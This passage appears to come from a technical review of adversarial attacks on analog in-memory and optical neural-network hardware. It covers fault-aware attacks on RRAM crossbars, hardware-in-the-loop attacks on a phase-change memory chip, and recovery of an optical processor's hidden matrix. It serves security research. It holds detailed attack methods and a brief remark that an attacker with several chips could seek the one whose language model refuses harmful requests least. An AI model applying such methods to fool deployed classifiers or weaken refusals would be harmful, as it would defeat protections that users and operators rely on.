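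Knowledge of the hardware cannot fully explain why the new surrogates were so effective. The low-error crossbar behaves almost like a digital chip, and the attacker never queried it, yet its accuracy fell from 17.15% to 1.95%. The high-error crossbar's scores may have been more useful for training the surrogates. Roy and colleagues do not report testing the new images on the digital network, which would help settle this. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 12.59% to 2.17% on the matching crossbar but did not fall on the low-error one, so good transfer between all three types appears only on CIFAR-10.

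They also ran Square Attack directly on the medium-error crossbar. The simulation was so slow that they allowed only 30 queries per image, compared with 1,000 in the earlier test. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 67.5% after 30 queries to the digital network. The crossbar's large advantage against Square Attack had disappeared, although 30 queries are too few to show how far an attacker with more queries could lower accuracy.

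### VADER: turning the victim's faults against it

Lv and colleagues' attack, VADER, requires much more access. The attacker has the network's weights and runs an electrical test on the victim device to find the cells that store the wrong value, and by how much they are off. These deviations, called $\theta$, are the victim's error profile. The attack then looks for pixels that matter more on the faulty device than they would on a perfect one:

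1. Build an ordinary adversarial example with PGD.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, once with the correct weights and once with the faulty ones, and subtract the first from the second.
3. Select the pixel with the largest difference.
4. Adjust all the pixels selected so far, following the sign of the difference, until the device gives a wrong label or the loss stops changing.
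5. If the label is still right, return to step 2, up to a limit of ten pixels.

A network with two layers shows what the difference measures. Let the layers have weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ with an activation function $f$ between them, so that $y_1 = W_1x$ and $y_2 = W_2f(y_1)$. Write $u$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $y_2$, and $D$ for the diagonal matrix of slopes $f'(y_1)$. On perfect hardware, the gradient with respect to the image is

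$$g = W_1^{\top} D\, W_2^{\top} u$$

The faults change the weights to $W_1+\theta_1$ and $W_2+\theta_2$. Lv and colleagues assume that $D$ and $u$ stay almost the same, because the network has been trained to tolerate the faults. The gradient on the faulty device is then

$$g' \approx (W_1+\theta_1)^{\top} D\, (W_2+\theta_2)^{\top} u$$

Multiplying this out and subtracting $g$ leaves

$$g_d = g' - g \approx W_1^{\top} D\,\theta_2^{\top} u + \theta_1^{\top} D\, W_2^{\top} u + \theta_1^{\top} D\,\theta_2^{\top} u$$

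Every term contains a deviation, so the difference is zero on a perfect device. The difference equals the faulty device's loss gradient minus the perfect device's, so following it favours changes that raise the faulty device's loss more than a fault-free copy's. This fits Lv and colleagues' observation that VADER images strongly disturbed the internal values of the faulty network but barely affected those of the fault-free one. Such images would probably transfer poorly to a device with different faults, and someone who checked them on an ordinary computer might notice nothing wrong.

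The pixel with the largest gradient difference may not do the most damage. Suppose two pixels have gradients of 0.9 and 0.1 on perfect hardware, and 0.9 and 0.4 on the victim. The differences are 0 and 0.3, so VADER selects the second pixel, although changing the first raises the victim's loss more than twice as fast. Lv and colleagues attribute VADER's success to defences that consider only the software. Adversarial training prepares the network for changes that are harmful on perfect hardware, but not for those that are harmful only because of the victim's faults.

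### How strong is VADER?

In simulations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, VADER succeeded almost every time against adversarially trained networks that resisted ordinary PGD. Lv and colleagues also tested a version with the fault-free gradient $g$ in place of the difference. It did only slightly better than PGD, so VADER's success depended on information about the faults. They did not report a version with the faulty device's full gradient $g'$, so it is unclear whether the subtraction helps or whether any attack with access to the faulty model would succeed.

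The algorithm alters at most ten pixels, about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, but sets no maximum for the change to each pixel. Lv and colleagues consider the altered pixels too faint to notice. However, *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator*, which simulated VADER-style attacks on MNIST, describes the size of the changes as unlimited, so a black pixel can become white, and shows digits with visibly broken strokes. A version of the attack that altered more pixels but limited each change was less conspicuous and improved the success rate by up to 19.9%.

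The original attack was far less successful in the same study, leaving the network with at least 60.5% accuracy. That study simulated faults only in the weights, while Lv and colleagues also simulated them in the bias terms that each neuron adds to its sum. VADER's near-perfect success may therefore depend on how the simulation represents faults.

A real attacker would also need an accurate map of the faults. Many chips represent each weight with a pair of cells, one for positive and one for negative values, and some faults in a pair leave the weight unchanged. The attack became weaker when the attacker wrongly assumed one cell per weight, or mapped only some of the layers. But faults in only the first two layers, which held less than 1% of the weights, were about as useful to the attacker as faults throughout the network. The study suggests that someone with physical access could create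 more faults by heating the chip.

Lv and colleagues propose on-device adversarial training, which accounts for the device's own faults. They write that it resists VADER but give no figures. It would also be expensive, since the manufacturer would have to train a separate network for every device and might have to repeat the training as RRAM cells drift with time and temperature. A convincing test would let the attacker map the retrained device and attack it again, using both VADER and ordinary PGD with the faulty gradient.

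### Why the errors help one network and harm another

Even without VADER, the faulty devices in Lv and colleagues' simulation were less robust than a fault-free network on a graphics processor. Under an ordinary attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 30.90% on the simulated RRAM device and 49.68% on the graphics processor. Roy and colleagues, by contrast, found that analog errors usually raised accuracy under an ordinary attack.

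The results disagree partly because the studies started with different kinds of networks. Roy and colleagues used networks without adversarial training, and at 2/255 the digital version misclassified almost every image. Errors that shift the class boundaries can then correct some of these classifications, and there are almost no correct ones left to change. Lv and colleagues used adversarially trained networks, which still classified about half of the attacked images correctly, so the same kind of shift could make correct classifications wrong as well as wrong ones correct.

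Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, tested this combination directly. They simulated adversarially trained networks on the medium-error and high-error crossbars and attacked them with 50-step PGD that ignored the hardware. For a 10-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was:

| Budget in training | Hardware | No attack | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
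|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Digital | 84.55% | 69.42% | 16.20% |
| 2/255 | High-error crossbar | 75.98% | 66.26% | 27.79% |
| 6/255 | Digital | 75.22% | 67.25% | 37.69% |
| 6/255 | High-error crossbar | 69.27% | 62.88% | 42.20% |

The crossbars lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks when the attack stayed within the budget used in training, and usually raised it when the attack exceeded that budget. Adversarial training also made the networks more sensitive to analog errors. Without an attack, adversarially trained networks lost about twice as much accuracy on the crossbars as ordinary networks did.

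Tao and colleagues conclude that crossbars and adversarial training can work well together if the designer balances them carefully. But training with a larger budget on digital hardware seems to be a simpler option. In the second and third rows of the table, it loses about as much ordinary accuracy as moving the weakly trained network to the crossbar, and it is more accurate under both attacks. These crossbar results are also for an attacker who ignores the crossbar, and a hardware-in-the-loop attack would probably reduce its advantage further.

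Retraining also complicates the comparison by Lv and colleagues. They had retrained their RRAM version to tolerate faults, so it was 91.13% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 85.11% for the version on the graphics processor. Networks often become less robust as they become more accurate on ordinary images, as the two digital rows above illustrate. The retraining may therefore account for much of the 19-point drop under attack. On MNIST, where both versions were almost equally accurate without an attack, the drop was only about 1 point.

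The effect of hardware errors also depends on what the attacker knows. If the attacker ignores the errors, the victim differs from the model used to craft the adversarial examples, so fewer of them transfer. An attacker who has measured the errors can treat them as part of the network and, as VADER shows, can even use them to choose where to attack.

### Training networks to tolerate analog errors

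Manufacturers train networks to tolerate analog errors mainly to keep the networks accurate. *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026) explains that non-ideality-aware training, also called hardware-aware training, simulates these errors in each forward pass and adjusts the weights to compensate. Unlike fine-tuning individual chips, this can prepare one set of weights for many different devices.

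Such training may also make attacks harder. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2024) found that it significantly improved the adversarial robustness of networks that run on memristors, even with limited knowledge of the errors that the hardware would make in use. Memristors are a class of device that includes RRAM cells.

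The methods for this training are also useful to attackers. In *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) run the network forward with realistic, complicated noise but compute the gradient as if the noise were simpler. This improved image classification accuracy by up to 5.3% compared with standard noise-aware training. The hardware-in-the-loop attack similarly combines a realistic forward pass with a simplified gradient calculation. Anyone with the manufacturer's training code could therefore turn it into most of an adaptive attack by keeping the weights fixed and updating the pixels instead.

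Recent work still focuses on accuracy. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou et al., 2026) adapts noise-aware training to transformers. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (Wang et al., 2025) prepares networks for noise whose strength changes over time, and reports that robustness on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.3% to 97.6%. "Robustness" here means keeping accuracy despite analog noise, not resisting adversarial examples.

*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) avoids retraining by rewriting a network's weights and inputs in an equivalent form that analog errors affect less. The method recovered accuracy in image classifiers and language models on two types of simulated memory. If such methods bring analog chips close to exact arithmetic, attackers will have less need to know the hardware. On CIFAR-10, the low-error crossbar gave no protection against white-box PGD,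 even when the attacker did not model the crossbar.

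## A physical phase-change memory chip attacked in the loop

The attacks on analog hardware described so far all ran in simulation. Lammie and colleagues at IBM attacked a fabricated chip and published the results in *Nature Communications* in February 2025. In their hardest test, the attacker had full access to the chip, including its internal signals. The chip was still harder to fool than a simulated digital accelerator. However, the attack did not average its gradients over the chip's noise, and an attack that did might remove some of that advantage.

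### Programming noise, read noise and drift

The chip stores weights in phase-change memory (PCM). Each memory device contains a speck of material that conducts electricity well in its crystalline state and poorly in its disordered state. A current pulse heats the material and changes how much of it is crystalline, which sets the conductance. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes the chip's 64 cores, each with a grid of 256 × 256 cells, which together can hold about 4.2 million weights. Each cell has four PCM devices, two for positive values and two for negative.

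The chip writes a weight over several attempts, each time applying a pulse, reading the conductance, and adjusting the next pulse to reduce the error. In Le Gallo and colleagues' version, it stops when the conductance is close enough to the target or after 30 attempts. The remaining error, called programming noise, is random when the weight is written but then stays in place, so it is part of the chip's error profile.

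*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) explains that programming noise does not come directly from lasting differences between devices, because the repeated corrections remove most of those differences. Writing the same weights again should therefore produce largely new errors, so an owner whose error profile had leaked could replace it without replacing the chip.

Read noise changes while the chip is computing, so it is per-run randomness. Each device's conductance fluctuates slowly and sometimes jumps between levels, and the surrounding circuits add noise to the outputs.

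PCM devices also lose conductance over time, which is called drift. If a device has conductance $G(t_0)$ at time $t_0$ after programming, its conductance at a later time $t$ is

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

The exponent $\nu$ varies between devices. When $t$ is 1,000 times $t_0$, for example, a device with $\nu = 0.05$ keeps 71% of its conductance and one with $\nu = 0.06$ keeps 66%. Scaling up a core's outputs corrects the average loss but not the differences between devices. In simulations by Lammie and colleagues, drift lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% to 83.7% after a day and to 80.9% after a week.

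Most of the chip's error appears to be fixed rather than random. Le Gallo and colleagues sent 2,048 random inputs through each core and calculated the weights that best fit the outputs. When they used one device per weight, inaccurate weights caused nearly all of the error. With up to two devices per weight, the weights were more accurate and the remaining error became noticeable. Some of that remaining error also comes from repeatable effects, such as voltage loss in the wires, which an attacker could in principle learn.

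### One network on five platforms

Lammie and colleagues trained a small ResNet network on CIFAR-10, then retrained it with noise on the weights to prepare it for analog hardware. They compared five versions:

| Platform | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Original network in software | 88.42% |
| Network retrained with noise, in software | 87.80% |
| Simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights | 86.56% |
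| Simulated analog chip | 84.85% |
| Real analog chip | 84.31% |

The researchers used PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel. OnePixel changes only a few pixels and uses the network's scores instead of gradients. An attack counted as successful if the network classified the original image correctly but misclassified the altered one. They increased the perturbation budget and the number of steps together, stopping before the changes were large enough to alter what a person would see in the image.

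All three attacks succeeded least often on the real chip. Retraining with noise made the software network harder to fool, and the digital accelerator was harder to fool than either software version. The simulated analog chip performed similarly to the real one. Lammie and colleagues plot the success rates as curves without stating the values for the chip, so the chip's advantage is hard to compare with results from other studies. In a simulation with photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species, the analog version was again the most robust.

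This first comparison favours the real chip because that chip faced a transfer attack, with adversarial examples built on the simulated chip. On the other four platforms, the attacker built each example on the platform under attack.

The network also lost more accuracy on the chip than the design requires. It was 4.1 percentage points less accurate there than the original was in software, whereas Le Gallo and colleagues lost less than one point with a similar network, which reached 92.81% on the chip. In simulations with only weight noise, the network matched the chip's robustness only when the noise lowered accuracy by 5 points. Noise that lowered it by 1 or 2.5 points gave much less protection. A chip as accurate as Le Gallo and colleagues' might therefore be considerably easier to attack.

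### Fixed noise and recurring noise

To find out which type of noise provides the protection, Lammie and colleagues simulated chips with one source of noise at a time. They added the noise to either the weights or the outputs of each grid, and drew it once or redrew it repeatedly while the network ran. They adjusted its strength so that every type reduced average accuracy by the same amount, then attacked the simulated chips with PGD.

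Noise that recurred gave no more protection than noise that stayed fixed. Output noise gave more protection than weight noise, and stronger noise gave more than weaker noise. One difference between weight noise and output noise is clear from the formula for a single output:

$$y = \sum_j (w_j + e_j)\,x_j + n$$

Here $x_j$ are the inputs, $w_j$ the intended weights, $e_j$ the weight errors and $n$ the output noise. If the weight errors are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, their combined effect has standard deviation $\sigma\|x\|_2$. With 100 inputs of 0.1 each and $\sigma = 0.12$, this standard deviation is 0.12. Halving the inputs reduces it to 0.06 but doesn't change the output noise.

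Lammie and colleagues suggest that this dependence on the input makes weight noise less protective. They conclude that the noise's magnitude and type (whether its effect depends on the input) matter most, while its location and recurrence matter very little. But their experiments cannot separate type from location, because all the weight noise depended on the input and none of the output noise did.

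The result for recurrence could show whether a chip's fixed errors protect it by being secret, but only if the attacker and the victim had different errors, which the paper does not specify. If both had the same errors, the attacker faced an ordinary deterministic network with nothing secret about it, and the extra robustness would have to come from how the noise changed the network or from a weak attack. If the errors differed, the experiment resembles an attack from a second device, and unknown fixed errors protected the victim about as well as fresh noise did.

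The second reading is somewhat more likely, because Lammie and colleagues repeated the tests ten times on platforms with random noise. Repeating them would be pointless if the noise were fixed, unless they redrew it each time. But they may also have built new adversarial examples for each repetition, in which case the attacker and the victim could still have shared the same errors.

Even if secrecy did help, the equality would probably not hold for an attacker who can measure the victim's fixed errors.

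### Measuring the weights and attacking through them

The hardware-in-the-loop attack requires the attacker to measure the chip first. Roy and colleagues' simulated attacker knew the exact weights, but on a real chip the stored weights differ from the intended ones. The PGD version works as follows:

1. Send 2,000 random inputs through each grid of memory cells and record the outputs.
2. Calculate the weights that best explain those outputs.
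3. Run the current image through the chip, recording the inputs to every layer and the final scores.
4. On an ordinary computer, use these recordings and the estimated weights to calculate the gradient, ignoring rounding steps as in BPDA.
5. Change the image and repeat from step 3, measuring the weights again when drift has made the estimates inaccurate.

Step 2 is a least-squares problem. With inputs $x_b$ and measured outputs $\tilde{y}_b$, the estimated weights are

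$$\hat{G} = \underset{G}{\mathrm{argmin}} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left\|G x_b - \tilde{y}_b\right\|_2$$

Many measurements can reveal an error much smaller than the read noise. Suppose that a weight should be 0.50, that the chip stores 0.47, and that each output has a random error of about 0.1. A single measurement would not reveal the difference of 0.03. Each output depends on 256 weights, so if the random inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error of the estimate after 2,000 measurements is

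$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2000-256-1}} \approx 0.0024$$

The fixed error is more than ten times larger than this, so the attacker can see it clearly.

The attack is slow because each step depends on the result of the previous one, and the chip drifts in the meantime. Lammie and colleagues therefore used only 1,000 test images. They also had laboratory software that could record the inputs and outputs of every layer. They suggest that an outside attacker could probe the chip's voltages or use a side channel (inferring the values from physical signals). This would require considerable knowledge of the hardware.

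On the real chip, the hardware-in-the-loop attack succeeded more often than examples built on the simulated chip. It was still less effective than an attack built and tested on the digital accelerator, for both PGD and OnePixel. Lammie and colleagues conclude that the chip is inherently robust even when the attacker has unrestricted access.

### Gradients from a single noisy run

This conclusion depends on how well the attack dealt with read noise. Measuring the weights averages out most of the noise in the weight estimates, but the layer inputs and final scores appear to come from a single run at each step. EOT would average gradients over repeated runs, but the methods section does not describe doing this.

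A single run can give a misleading gradient. Suppose the input to a neuron is 0.02 on average, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. The input is negative on about 34% of runs, which switches the neuron off. The gradient calculation leaves out the image's effect through this neuron on those runs and includes it in full on the other 66%. Averaging over 100 runs would give the neuron close to two-thirds of its full weight at every step.

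Sitawarin and colleagues found that noisy gradients can make a randomised defence look much stronger than it is. Noisy gradients may also have weakened Lammie and colleagues' attack.

The results of the gradient-free attacks, Square Attack and OnePixel, are inconclusive. Lammie and colleagues note that defences that merely hide gradients do not affect these attacks, but both select changes by comparing scores, and noise can make a useless change look helpful on a single run. Averaging the scores over several runs would reduce this problem.

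In the experiments, standard attacks worked less well on this chip than on the digital accelerator, even when the attacker had full access. The results do not establish how well the chip would withstand an attacker who averages over the noise, so the remaining robustness may be partly due to poor gradients.

A stronger attacker could use the estimated weights to build a digital copy of the chip. The attacker would add simulated read noise to the copy, average the gradient over many draws of that noise, and test only the finished images on the real chip. Hundreds of attack steps would then be easy to run, and drift would matter only between the measurement and the final test. The copy would probably be accurate, because Le Gallo and colleagues almost reproduced their chip's accuracy by simulating just the weight errors and the 8-bit rounding. However, similar accuracy does not guarantee similar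 gradients. Lammie and colleagues did not report such an attack.

### Whether the examples work on other chips

Lammie and colleagues claim that adversarial examples are specific to one analog chip, and therefore not useful for attacking many devices at once. This is an inference, since they did not test a second chip.

Some of their results suggest that examples can transfer. The simulated chip reproduced the typical size of the real chip's errors but drew the individual errors at random. Examples built on it still succeeded about as often on the real chip as in simulation, so many of them worked despite a different set of fixed errors. The hardware-in-the-loop attack did better, so knowing the individual chip helps somewhat, but any other inaccuracies in the simulation also contribute to the difference.

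A direct test would be to write the same network onto two chips, build adversarial examples on one and try them on the other. The test could also be done with only one chip by writing the network onto it twice, because the programming noise should be largely new each time. Both tests should use PGD with averaged gradients rather than a minimum-distortion attack.

### Larger language models

Lammie and colleagues also simulated an attack on RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the chip can hold. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The attack used gradients to find replacement words that would change the model's answer while keeping the meaning similar. The simulated analog chip was again harder to fool than the digital accelerator, and its accuracy without an attack was 81.96%,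 compared with 82.69% for the accelerator.

The success rates are hard to interpret because the altered sentences do not always keep their meaning. In one published example, the original sentence asks whether someone wants to see historic sights and visit museums and art galleries. The altered version reads "Dodo want go see see sights and tour traditional, movie?" The second sentence in the pair asks about museums and art galleries, so it no longer follows from the altered one. A model that changes its answer is right, but the attack would count as a success. This problem affects every platform, so the analog chip may still be more robust than the others.

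Lammie and colleagues expect analog chips to become less robust as engineers reduce the noise. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026) review several of the many ways to do this in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, including splitting numbers across memory cells, error-correcting codes, and refining analog results with more precise calculations. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, a 2026 paper on large language models, identifies programming noise and converter noise as the main errors and uses calibration to reduce the converter noise.

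Designers could instead add noise deliberately, as Lammie and colleagues suggest, choosing the types that give the most protection for a small loss of accuracy. Such a design would need testing with EOT.

Follow-up work on language models has concentrated on keeping them accurate. Büchel and colleagues trained two models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to tolerate noise measured on the same chip design. In simulations, programming noise lowered the average score of the original Phi-3-mini on nine benchmarks from 70.0% to 62.0%. The retrained version scored 66.2% with the noise. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) adapts language models to analog chips without retraining the whole model for the hardware. Büchel and colleagues' benchmarks did not include adversarial attacks, but they did measure how often the models refused harmful requests:

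| Phi-3-mini version | Harmful requests refused, no noise | Harmful requests refused, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 73.3% ± 6.7 |
| Retrained for analog hardware | 81.5% | 80.7% ± 2.5 |

The ± figures measure the variation between random draws of the noise. Each draw represents a different set of programming errors, so two chips running the original model could differ noticeably in how often they refuse. An attacker with several chips could look for the one that refuses least. Retraining greatly reduced this variation, but it may also make attacks transfer better, because an input that works on one chip is more likely to work on another that behaves similarly.

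## An optical processor with a secret random matrix

An optical processing unit (OPU) multiplies its input by a large random matrix whose values even its owner does not know. This randomness is deliberate, whereas the defences on chips use errors that engineers would normally try to remove. In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) made an OPU one layer of an image classifier, so an attacker who copied every file on the computer would still lack part of the network.

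### How scattered light multiplies by a matrix

The French company LightOn, where several of the researchers worked, makes the OPU. Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues (2019), in *Don't take it lightly*, describe how it works. An array of tiny mirrors, each either on or off, imprints the input on a laser beam. The beam passes through a material that scatters light, such as white paint, and a camera records the pattern that comes out. Light from every mirror reaches every camera pixel by many paths, which change its strength and its phase (its position in the wave's cycle). A complex number describes both. For an input $x$ of ones and zeros, the camera records

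$$m = |Ux|^2$$

where $U$ is the matrix of these complex numbers. The camera measures only intensity, so the phase of $Ux$ is lost.

Suppose the light from two mirrors reaches one pixel as $1+2i$ and $1+i$. With only the first mirror on, the intensity is $1^2+2^2=5$, and with only the second it is $1^2+1^2=2$. With both on, the light adds up to $2+3i$, and the intensity is $2^2+3^2=13$ instead of $5+2=7$ because the waves interfere.

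The material does not change after manufacture, so $U$ stays fixed, and each OPU has a different matrix. This per-device randomness replaces a whole layer instead of slightly disturbing one. The device can handle up to a million inputs and a million outputs.

### Training around the processor

Backpropagation, the usual training method, passes the error signal backwards through each layer using that layer's weights, so it can't be used through an OPU whose matrix is unknown. It also needs a useful slope at each step, and the step that turns the network's values into ones and zeros for the mirrors has none.

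Cappelli and colleagues go around both obstacles with direct feedback alignment (DFA). Let $e$ be the difference between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. DFA multiplies $e$ by a fixed random matrix $B$ and sends the result straight to the layer below the OPU. If that layer has inputs $h$, weights $W_1$ and outputs $f(a)$, where $a = W_1h$, its update is proportional to

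$$\delta W_1 = -\left[(Be)\odot f'(a)\right]h^{\top}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With ten classes and 512 values entering the OPU, $B$ has 512 rows and ten columns. Training works even though $B$ is random, because the network's weights gradually settle into an arrangement in which this signal roughly agrees with the one backpropagation would give.

The first defence replaced the middle of VGG-16's three final layers with an OPU. The layers above the OPU learned by backpropagation, and the layer just below it learned by DFA. The convolution layers further down learned by backpropagation from the DFA signal.

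On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under white-box PGD was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than for an ordinary VGG-16. The defence also helped against query-based attacks, which never use the matrix, so publishing it should not weaken the protection against them. The strongest of these attacks fooled the ordinary network on every image within 15,000 queries, but the defended one on only 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images. Cappelli and colleagues used a simulated OPU for this test and traced the gain to the combination of binary inputs and a random projection.

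PGD examples transferred from an ordinary VGG-16 also did 15 to 45 points less damage on CIFAR-10 and 3 to 10 points less on CIFAR-100. Here the training method alone explained the gain, because a network trained with DFA but without an OPU was more robust to these examples than one trained with both.

### Adding the processor to robust networks

The follow-up, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, starts from networks that are already robust. It takes adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and freezes their convolution layers. A new classifier then replaces the old one:

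$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_3\,\left|U\,\mathrm{sign}(W_1x)\right|^2\right)$$

Here $x$ is the vector of features from the convolution layers, and only $W_1$ and $W_3$ need training. Training them takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor and uses only unaltered images. The OPU had 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs.

Cappelli and colleagues tested nine networks with AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD, a minimum-distortion attack and Square Attack. The new classifier raised accuracy under attack for all nine, and accuracy on ordinary images fell noticeably for only one. It also improved accuracy against adversarial examples built on the original network. Using the defended network's loss to set the step size did not strengthen this transfer attack.

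Cappelli and colleagues simulated the defence on one of the networks and removed its parts one at a time to find the source of the gains. Accuracy under the PGD attack dropped sharply when the attacker knew the matrix or when backpropagation replaced DFA. Removing the binary step or the squared magnitude had no effect. They therefore credit the gains to the hidden matrix and the training method, and suggest that DFA produces partly robust features. They keep the squared magnitude because an attacker could trivially recover the matrix without it.

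In the same experiment with Square Attack, the defended network resisted the attack better than the original. Retraining the network's ordinary final layer from scratch on unaltered images, without an OPU, helped just as much, so no part of the defence accounted for the improvement. Cappelli and colleagues do not explain why retraining helped. The retrained network has exact gradients, so a white-box attack could test whether it is more robust or only harder for Square Attack to search.

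### An unrelated matrix in the backward pass

The white-box attacks on ROPUST used BPDA, with the real OPU in the forward pass and a substitute in the backward pass. The substitute replaced the derivative of the binary step with the derivative of tanh, a standard choice, and replaced the hidden matrix $U$ with an unrelated random matrix $R$.

Let $s$ be the binary input to the OPU, $z = Us$ the light before the camera, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the camera's readings. The correct gradient for $s$, and what it becomes with $R$ in place of $U$, are

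$$2\,\mathrm{Re}\left(U^{\dagger}(z\odot g)\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 2\,\mathrm{Re}\left(R^{\dagger}(z\odot g)\right)$$

where $\dagger$ means the transpose with every entry conjugated. Because $R$ is independent of $U$, the second vector points in a random direction relative to the first. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two such vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.04$, and each entry has the right sign about half the time. Training cannot improve the match, since DFA uses $B$ and not $R$.

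This is a very weak substitute because a random matrix, unlike the identity function in attacks on rounding, carries no information about the layer it replaces. The first paper also tried an attack that used the DFA signal as its gradient, and found that BPDA did no better. Neither result is much evidence of how well an attacker with a good approximation to $U$ would do.

### Partial knowledge of the matrix

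Cappelli and colleagues then tested what happens when the attacker does know something about $U$. Recovering it from intensities is a form of phase retrieval, the problem of working out lost phases. Instead of running a slow retrieval algorithm many times, they modelled its result as a mixture:

$$U' = \alpha U + (1-\alpha)R$$

The attacker uses $U'$ in the backward pass, which ranges from pure noise at $\alpha=0$ to the true matrix at $\alpha=1$. The experiment also varied the share of columns built with this formula; the rest stayed random.

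Robustness fell suddenly as the attacker's knowledge grew, and crude knowledge was enough. A short calculation suggests why. If $U$ and $R$ have entries of the same typical size, the correlation between $U'$ and $U$ is $\rho=\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}$, and an entry of the gradient has the right sign with a probability of roughly $1/2+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$:

| α (all columns) | Correlation with the true matrix | Chance that a sign is right |
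|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 87% |

At $\alpha=0.3$, about 322 of the 512 signs are right, compared with 256 by chance. PGD takes many steps, so even a modest advantage can add up to a successful attack.

To place real attackers on this scale, Cappelli and colleagues used the retrieval algorithm that *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry* (Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues, 2019) had tested on an OPU. They found that it reached only the part of the scale where the defended network was still more robust than the original. They attribute this to such algorithms trying to reproduce the OPU's outputs, which a matrix can do well without being close to $U$.

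### How long retrieval takes

The algorithm relies on the attacker's control of the input. If the attacker sends the difference between two inputs through the OPU, the camera records the squared distance between their two complex outputs. Distances to three or more reference points fix an output's position in the complex plane. Once the attacker has the complex outputs for enough known inputs, they can find $U$ by solving linear equations, as with the weights of the phase-change chip.

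The first defence paper estimates that for about 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, retrieval with a relative error of 32% takes 72 minutes. Halving the error quadruples the time, so reaching 8% would take about 19 hours. At the largest size, the matrix alone would fill about 8 terabytes.

However, these figures do not describe the defence that the researchers attacked. The 72 minutes and the 32% match the largest test by Gupta and colleagues, where 32% is the error of an image reconstructed using the matrix, not of the matrix itself. Their smaller tests were much faster:

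| Inputs | Outputs | Time to compute the matrix | Error of the reconstructed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 1.0 minute | 10.2% |
| 1,024 | 131,072 | 4.0 minutes | 6.2% |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 6.2 minutes | 21.5% |
| 16,384 | 196,608 | 72.0 minutes | 32.0% |

The white-box tests of both defences used 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. The matrix in the first row has about eight times as many entries, and an ordinary processor computed it in a minute. Nineteen hours of access is therefore a reasonable estimate for a much larger OPU, but it is far too high for the tested one. A defender could slow the attacker down with a larger matrix, though neither paper measures how robustness changes with size.

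Methods for measuring such matrices are also improving. *Broadband Control of Light through Complex Media* (Maestre Morote, Mounaix and colleagues, 2026) recovered the complete matrix of an optical fibre without an external reference beam or complex phase retrieval. Measuring an OPU's matrix is a closely related problem.

### Whether matching the outputs is enough

Many different matrices produce the same camera readings. Multiplying a row of $U$ by a complex number of magnitude 1 changes the phase of that pixel's light but not its intensity. Conjugating a row also leaves the intensity unchanged, because the inputs are real. No algorithm can tell these matrices apart from the readings, so a retrieved matrix may look completely unlike $U$ entry by entry.

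The attacker does not need to tell them apart. Take the pixel from the earlier example, with entries $1+2i$ and $1+i$ and both mirrors on. The gradient of its intensity with respect to the first input is

$$2\,\mathrm{Re}\left((1-2i)(2+3i)\right) = 16$$

Multiplying the row by $i$ gives the entries $-2+i$ and $-1+i$, which add up to $-3+2i$. The intensity is still 13, and the gradient is

$$2\,\mathrm{Re}\left((-2-i)(-3+2i)\right) = 16$$

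The rotated matrix works as long as the attacker uses it for the whole calculation. Combining the rotated entry with the original light, $2+3i$, would give −2, which has the wrong sign.

A matrix that reproduces the readings for every binary input must also give the right gradient. Each pixel's gradient depends only on the intensity from each mirror alone and on the interference between pairs of mirrors. The attacker can work out both from the readings. In the example, the interference is $13-5-2=6$, and the gradient for the first input is $2\times5+6=16$. With 512 inputs, there are 131,328 single mirrors and pairs to measure, which takes about seven seconds at the 20,000 projections per second that Gupta and colleagues give for the OPU. A real attack would take longer, because one or two mirrors reflect little light and the camera is inaccurate at low intensities.

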